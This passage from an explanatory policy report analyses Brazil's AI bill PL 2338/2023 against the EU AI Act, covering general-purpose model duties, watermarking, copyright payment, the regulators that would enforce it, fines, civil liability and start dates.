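The EU exempts open-source developers from preparing the usual technical documentation, unless their model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

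Many companies build on a model without obtaining a copy, using an application programming interface (API) that connects their software to the developer's servers. Article 32 requires the developer to cooperate with these companies for as long as it provides and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. If the startup's legal-advice service began inventing court rulings after a model update, the developer would have to help the startup find a fix. Gomes limited the duty to the developer's share in the chain. Article 32 also covers "other models of integration", which could include downloadable weights, but a developer that offers no support after release might owe very little.

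### Severe risks from the most capable models

The bill's duties on general-purpose AI do not mention systems that escape human control or that help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Developers would still have to consider such risks where they are reasonably foreseeable and threaten fundamental rights, which in Brazil include the rights to life and security. The definition of systemic risk is therefore broad enough to cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen, though it was written with other harms in mind.

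The bill does not set out any specific method for dealing with these dangers. It does not require adversarial testing, in which experts deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, or outside evaluation before release. The general-purpose articles also do not require companies to protect a model's weights from theft. A company could document a serious remaining risk and release the model without breaking article 30, but if the model was generative, article 31 would still require the company to have taken measures to reduce the risk.

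Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define in advance what level of risk they consider acceptable. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

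Another gap is that article 1 exempts work before release. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and experiment on it internally without having to meet any of the general-purpose duties, unless it put the model into service or tested it in real conditions.

### Marking synthetic content

Article 19 requires AI systems that generate synthetic content to include an identifier in it, so that others can verify its authenticity or trace its origin and later changes. Synthetic content means images, video, audio, text or other information that AI has generated or significantly modified. The ANPD would provide a library of software to help developers comply, ideally based on a widely recognised international standard.

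The identifier can be invisible, such as a watermark or metadata (information stored in the file) that only software can detect, so a person who receives a fake video on a messaging app may not notice it. Article 19 does not prohibit removing the identifier. It also adjusts the duty to the state of the art and the context of use, which matters most for text, because rewriting the text easily destroys a watermark. Artistic and entertainment works may carry the notice in their credits or metadata if there is no risk of spreading false information.

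Article 19 requires an identifier, but not a label that people can see. Data Privacy Brasil complains that the bill has no specific instruments against AI-generated disinformation, such as compulsory marking of content that AI has modified, which is fair only if it means a visible label. The EU requires both. Developers must make synthetic output detectable by machines, and deployers must generally disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

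### Copyright from disclosure to payment

The copyright rules in articles 62 to 65 are not limited to general-purpose or generative AI. A developer that uses protected works must publish a summary of them on an easily accessible website, subject to trade secret protection and later regulation. A songwriter could learn little from a summary as vague as "a large collection of Brazilian lyrics", but a list of every work might reveal how the developer built its dataset.

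Article 63 provides an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. Research bodies, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions may use protected works to research and develop AI if they have lawful access, have no commercial purpose and use only what they need. Their use must not harm the rights holders' economic interests or compete with the normal sale of the works. They must store copies securely and only for as long as necessary. The exception excludes institutions controlled by or otherwise linked to a for-profit AI supplier, which stops a company from training its model through an affiliated laboratory.

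Outside that exception, article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works. If they object after training, the company remains liable for any damage it has already caused. The article does not specify how to register a refusal, or whether a machine-readable notice on a website is enough. Current Brazilian copyright law generally requires the author's prior permission to use a work, and nothing in the article removes that requirement. The power to forbid is therefore better read as an addition to the existing right, though a company might read it as permission to train until someone objects.

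Article 65 requires any AI agent that uses protected works in mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. Rights holders can negotiate individually or through collective associations, or license their works for free. Payment must be calculated reasonably and proportionately, based on factors such as the size of the company and how far the AI's output competes with the original works. A large company whose music generator competes with songwriters should therefore pay more than a startup that uses their lyrics to train a hate-speech detector. But the article contains no rate or formula, and the copyright rules don't designate anyone to set the price if negotiations fail.

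Payment is due only to rights holders who live in Brazil or in a country that offers Brazilians equivalent protection. Neither the EU AI Act nor US federal law creates a right to payment for training, so most foreign authors would probably receive nothing at first. They could still forbid the use of their works, because article 64 does not limit that right by residence. The research exception in article 63 may not remove the duty to pay, because article 64 expressly excludes the uses that article 63 permits, but article 65, which covers payment, does not. A museum could therefore face a claim for payment, although that would defeat much of the purpose of the exception.

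EU copyright law is more favourable to developers. It allows them to carry out commercial text and data mining on works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the right. The AI Act also requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including identifying and respecting these reservations.

### The dispute over payment

Artists and publishers argue that the constitution already gives authors exclusive control over the use of their works. On this view, the power to refuse makes a licensing market possible, because a company has little reason to pay for works it can use without permission. Payment would also compensate authors whose work helps train a competing product.

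Technology companies reply that this protection would weaken Brazil's AI industry. Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a statement by business groups, argued that compulsory payment would make commercial AI training unviable, and also objected to disclosure of the datasets. The objection to disclosure has less force against the Senate text, which requires only a summary and protects trade secrets. The objection to payment is more serious because, although collective associations can license large catalogues of music, no comparable body represents everyone who has written a web page, and a developer may need text from millions of them.

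The industry's case also depends on where training happens. The copyright rules do not state whether they cover works used abroad to train a model that is later sold in Brazil. If they do not cover such works, a foreign company could avoid payment while its Brazilian competitor had to pay, which would harm local developers and leave authors with little money. The EU addresses this problem in a recital to the AI Act, which states that providers should comply with the copyright-policy duty wherever they train their models.

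Gomes tried to satisfy both camps. He accepted one amendment by Senator Efraim Filho in full and seven others in part, including Marcos Rogério's proposal to remove copyright from the bill and debate it separately. However, the rules on payment stayed in the bill.

The dispute continued on 3 August 2026, when the Social Communication Council, an advisory body to Congress, debated payment for journalists and others whose material AI tools use (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Specialists and government representatives wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026), but that aim does not settle who should pay or for which uses.

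Article 62 defines the development of an AI system to include its "application". This matters to news publishers because it also gives them an argument for payment when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question, even if the chatbot was never trained on it. The chatbot's owner could respond that copyright protects the article's wording, not the facts it reports.

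## Who would enforce the law, and with what penalties

Existing authorities, rather than a single AI regulator, would enforce the bill, each in its own field, through the National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA), which the ANPD would coordinate. In a report on the Chamber's 12 public hearings of 2025, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) contrasts this approach with a more centralised European model. The contrast is only partly right, because national authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, although the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

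### The members of the SIA

Article 45 provides for four kinds of member:

- **The ANPD** would issue binding general rules on impact assessments, incident reports and the information that companies must publish. It could also audit high-risk systems and take anonymous complaints.
- **Sectoral regulators**, such as Anvisa for health products and Anatel for telecommunications, would write specific rules for AI in their industries, inspect companies and punish violations. The government would decide by decree which regulators belong to the SIA.
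- **The Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (CRIA)** would produce guidelines and give the ANPD, the regulators and civil society a place to coordinate.
- **The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA)** would give technical and scientific guidance. The bill leaves the details to later regulation.

Senator Laércio Oliveira wanted to add three representatives of business confederations. Gomes refused because the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interest groups.

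Private organisations would have a supporting role. The ANPD and sectoral regulators could accredit certifiers to check companies' governance, and the ANPD would keep a public register of these certifiers. Companies could also form non-profit associations to set technical standards and share experience, but not commercially sensitive information. Joining a code of good practice would be voluntary, though regulators would have to take it into account when setting penalties.

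The bill does not name Cade, the competition authority, as a member of the SIA. SIA bodies must tell Cade about possible competition problems, and Cade may order developers of high-risk systems to open their training data. In its submission to deputies, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asks for Cade to join the SIA and complains that the bill does not explain how the bodies would share this data.

### Who regulates what

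If a developer made a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, Anvisa would decide whether this use counts as high risk, receive the developer's impact assessment and punish violations. The ANPD would set the general requirements for the assessment. It would also act under the LGPD if the developer misused patients' scans.

Article 47 makes the ANPD the "residual regulator", with full power to write rules, inspect and punish in economic activities that no sectoral regulator covers, such as running a website that ranks job candidates for employers. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to delete this role, arguing that it concentrated too much power. Gomes kept it to fill a gap, and he was right to, since otherwise nobody could enforce the law against such a website.

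The division is less clear when a bank buys the same ranking tool to hire its own staff. Banking has a regulator, so article 47 does not obviously apply, but the Central Bank's legal powers concern the financial system, not recruitment. Some uses of AI could be covered by neither, because article 47 applies according to the company's economic activity and a sectoral regulator's power depends on its legal remit.

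Regulators may also disagree about the rules. Article 48 requires sectoral regulators to follow the ANPD's general rules, but article 16 gives them precedence on technical matters in their markets. Data Privacy Brasil predicts conflicting rules. It proposes letting sectoral regulators issue rules only within parameters the ANPD has already set, and letting the ANPD overturn their decisions on what is high risk. This would settle most conflicts, but Anvisa could not write rules for diagnostic tools until the ANPD had published its parameters, which could take years.

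### Incident reports, the database and sandboxes

Article 42 requires companies to report serious security incidents to the sectoral regulator. These include risks to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and grave violations of fundamental rights. The article also covers grave violations of freedom of expression, the integrity of information and the democratic process. Senator Marcos Rogério called this part ambiguous and tried to remove it along with the reference to fundamental rights, but Gomes kept both.

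The duty to report begins only after the regulator has set a deadline and criteria for what counts as a serious incident. If Anvisa never set them, the maker of the X-ray program would not have to report under this article, even if the program missed hundreds of cases. The EU AI Act sets the deadlines itself. Providers of high-risk systems must generally report within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

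The ANPD would run the public database of impact assessments with the sectoral regulators, which could also keep their own databases in a compatible format. The public database could miss some high-risk systems, because a company that wrongly skipped its assessment would have nothing in it. By contrast, the EU requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III before selling them.

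**Regulatory sandboxes** are supervised trials in which regulators relax some of their rules for a limited time. A company would test its system under an agreed plan before release, and the regulator could restrict or stop the trial. Small companies, startups and research institutions would have priority. Each regulator could relax only the rules within its own powers, so a Central Bank sandbox could not exempt a company from data protection law. Participants would remain liable for harm they cause to others.

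### Penalties

Article 50 provides for six penalties:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the violation;
- exclusion from sandboxes for up to five years;
- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, temporarily or permanently;
- a ban on processing certain databases.

Regulators must consider the seriousness of the violation, the harm, the company's good faith and finances, and any steps it took to correct the problem. In urgent cases the ANPD could act before the proceedings end, for instance with a fine that grows until the company complies.

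For banned systems, the authorities must at least impose a fine and, if the offender is a company, partly or fully suspend "its activities". Read literally, this wording might require a shop that used live facial recognition to stop some of its trading, not just switch off the cameras. Public bodies cannot be fined, so a police force that broke the same ban would face at most the other penalties.

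The maximum fine is unclear. The committee's text of December 2024 limits it "in total" to R$50 million per violation, then adds a garbled clause for private companies, "or up to 2%" of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The clause could mean that R$50 million caps the 2%, or that the 2% is an alternative that can exceed R$50 million.

| Annual revenue in Brazil, excluding taxes | 2% of revenue | Maximum if R$50 million is a cap | Maximum if the higher amount applies |
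|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$20 million | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | R$200 million |

The cap is the better reading. "In total" would have little purpose if a larger fine were possible, and the LGPD uses nearly the same figures with wording that clearly caps the 2% at R$50 million. On this reading, the larger company could pay at most 0.5% of its revenue for one violation. Fines for several violations could total more, because the cap applies to each one. Deputies could remove the doubt by copying the LGPD's wording.

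EU fines can be much higher. Using or selling a banned system can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €15 million or 3% for most other violations, including those by developers of general-purpose models, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is generally the lower of the two amounts. For a company with R$10 billion in worldwide turnover, 7% would be R$700 million, fourteen times the Brazilian cap.

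A company could also face penalties under several Brazilian laws at once. Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment under which only sectoral regulators would apply penalties and nobody would be punished twice for the same conduct, but Gomes rejected it. Article 50 requires regulators to take earlier final penalties into account, but a company that trained a biased system on unlawfully collected data could still be fined under both the LGPD and the AI law.

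### Civil liability and the burden of proof

Fines go to the state, so anyone harmed must seek compensation through civil liability. Pacheco's original bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage even without fault. The later text mostly refers courts to existing law. If the harm arises from a consumer relationship, the Consumer Protection Code applies, and companies are generally liable without fault. In other cases the Civil Code applies, and judges must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, and the kind of company involved.

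Article 37 is the main change for victims. It requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a serious disadvantage, for example in money or technical knowledge, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Suppose the X-ray program missed a patient's tuberculosis and she sued its developer. A patient can rarely show why such a program failed, so the developer would probably have to prove that the program was not defective or did not cause her harm. The Consumer Protection Code already lets judges reverse the burden, but article 37 also covers people who are not consumers, such as job applicants.

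The EU AI Act has no equivalent. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but a new product liability directive covers software and eases the burden of proof in complex cases. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### When the rules would start

Different parts of the law would take effect at different times. The periods in the table come from *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a guide by the compliance company FairNow. The guide misdates the Senate vote by a year, so its figures may also be unreliable.

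| Rules | Brazil, after enactment | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 180 days | 2 February 2025 |
| Generative AI | 180 days | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; 2 August 2026 for marking synthetic content, with extra time for existing systems |
| Copyright | 180 days | 2 August 2025, as part of the general-purpose rules |
| High-risk uses | Two years | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

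The EU postponed its high-risk rules. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. Even if Brazil enacted its law in January 2027, its high-risk rules would start after both new EU dates.

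FairNow says all provisions outside the three early groups would take effect after two years. If that includes the penalties, Brazil's bans would apply for about 18 months before anyone could fine a company for breaking them. The equivalent gap in the EU was six months.

### The constitutional objection and the government's bill

The most serious legal objection to the SIA is that a senator proposed it. Brazil's constitution reserves to the president the right to introduce bills that create federal administrative bodies, and the Supreme Court applies the same principle to bills that give such bodies new functions. The president's signature does not fix this. A company fined by the ANPD could therefore ask a court to annul the fine, arguing that the ANPD never validly received the power to impose it.

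In a close precedent from 2018, President Michel Temer vetoed the part of the LGPD that created the ANPD, because Congress had introduced it, and then created the authority by provisional measure.

The Senate tried to reduce the risk by changing the wording. The committee's text "established" the SIA, but the version that reached the Chamber only authorises the executive to establish it. This probably does not solve the problem, because the next articles still give the ANPD and other bodies detailed functions. Supporters can argue that these bodies already exist, and that Congress may pass laws that create costs for the executive. The Supreme Court accepted the second point in 2016, but only for laws that do not deal with the structure or functions of executive bodies.

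The government responded in December 2025 with a separate bill, PL 6237/2025, which CGI.br (2026) describes as a complement meant to avoid the defect. The bill, reproduced by Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, would keep the ANPD as general rule-maker and residual regulator but change the system around it:

- A Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, would sit at the top. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulators to carry out.
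- The CRIA would become an advisory committee of civil society and business, including people whom AI affects. This is close to what Gomes had refused.
- The ANPD's residual power would extend from economic to "economic and social" activities, which could bring in charities and churches.
- Regulators could designate general-purpose models as having "material relevance", though the bill does not define the term or attach duties to it.
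- Sectoral regulators could require a qualified technical professional to take responsibility for a high-risk system.

PL 6237 lists no penalties and grants no rights to affected persons, so it would do little without PL 2338. It refers to impact assessments and other obligations "provided for in this Law" that it does not create, which suggests that the government expects Congress to merge the two bills.

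The ministerial council could settle disputes between regulators, and voters could hold the government responsible for the result. But its member ministries use AI in policing and welfare, so they would be approving guidelines for the bodies that supervise them. The council would have to consult regulators first but could ignore their advice.

### Whether the ANPD should coordinate

In May 2024, the ANPD argued that sectoral regulators need a central coordinator because AI crosses the boundaries between industries, and that the ANPD was the best candidate (ANPD, 2024). Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, disagreed at a Chamber hearing in September 2025. She argued in her slides, which the Câmara dos Deputados published, that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve.

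Kaufman proposed that the SIA's members elect a coordinator from among themselves for a two-year term. The coordinator would harmonise the regulators' rules and help them share good practice. Ministries would regulate industries that have no agency, so the Ministry of Labour might oversee the recruitment website. She made training a precondition for both the agencies and the ministries.

Her point about personal data is weaker for the uses this bill regulates most strictly than for AI in general, because hiring, welfare, education, policing and biometric identification all involve information about people. Sectoral regulators know their industries better, but the bill already puts them in charge there. A rotating coordinator would also have to hand over the public database and its dealings with foreign authorities every two years. Ministries are also less independent of the government than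 agencies are. A better compromise would be to keep the ANPD as permanent coordinator and let the sectoral regulators elect the chair of the CRIA.

A more practical worry is whether the ANPD has the capacity to enforce the law. In September 2025 the government turned it from an authority into a regulatory agency by provisional measure and provided for 200 specialist posts. That puts it on a similar legal footing to Anvisa and Anatel. But it must also enforce a 2025 law on protecting children online. According to an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), Brazil is copying the EU's risk categories without the institutions to run them. The article cites the European Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high risk, and surveys in which 33% of European startups thought their products would be. If Brazilian companies are as unsure, many would ask for a ruling,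 and the ANPD would have to answer those that have no other regulator.

### What regulators already do

The ANPD has begun to work on AI without waiting for the law. In March 2026 it started a sandbox with three companies, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. Metatext is testing security for autonomous agents, Synapse AI a railway management system, and Prevvine a medical assistant. The first cycle set up the test environments, and the ANPD's July report found that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo centre involved in the project. The trial was due to run until December 2026. Even the railway project uses pseudonymised data, which suggests that the ANPD's expertise is relevant beyond obvious privacy cases. But supervising three companies that volunteered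 is much easier than inspecting a national market.

Anatel has gone further than the ANPD in one respect, because its rules already bind companies. Since April 2025, its general regulation has required telecommunications providers that use AI to follow eight principles, including non-discrimination, transparency and data protection. The securities regulator, CVM, created a financial technology division in July 2026, whose tasks include writing guidelines on advanced analytical tools.

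The most detailed rules are in medicine. A resolution by the Federal Council of Medicine, in effect from 26 August 2026, leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and forbids AI systems to communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient. Hospitals and clinics that develop or buy AI must set up internal governance. A hospital using the X-ray program would therefore need a doctor to review its findings whether or not the bill becomes law.
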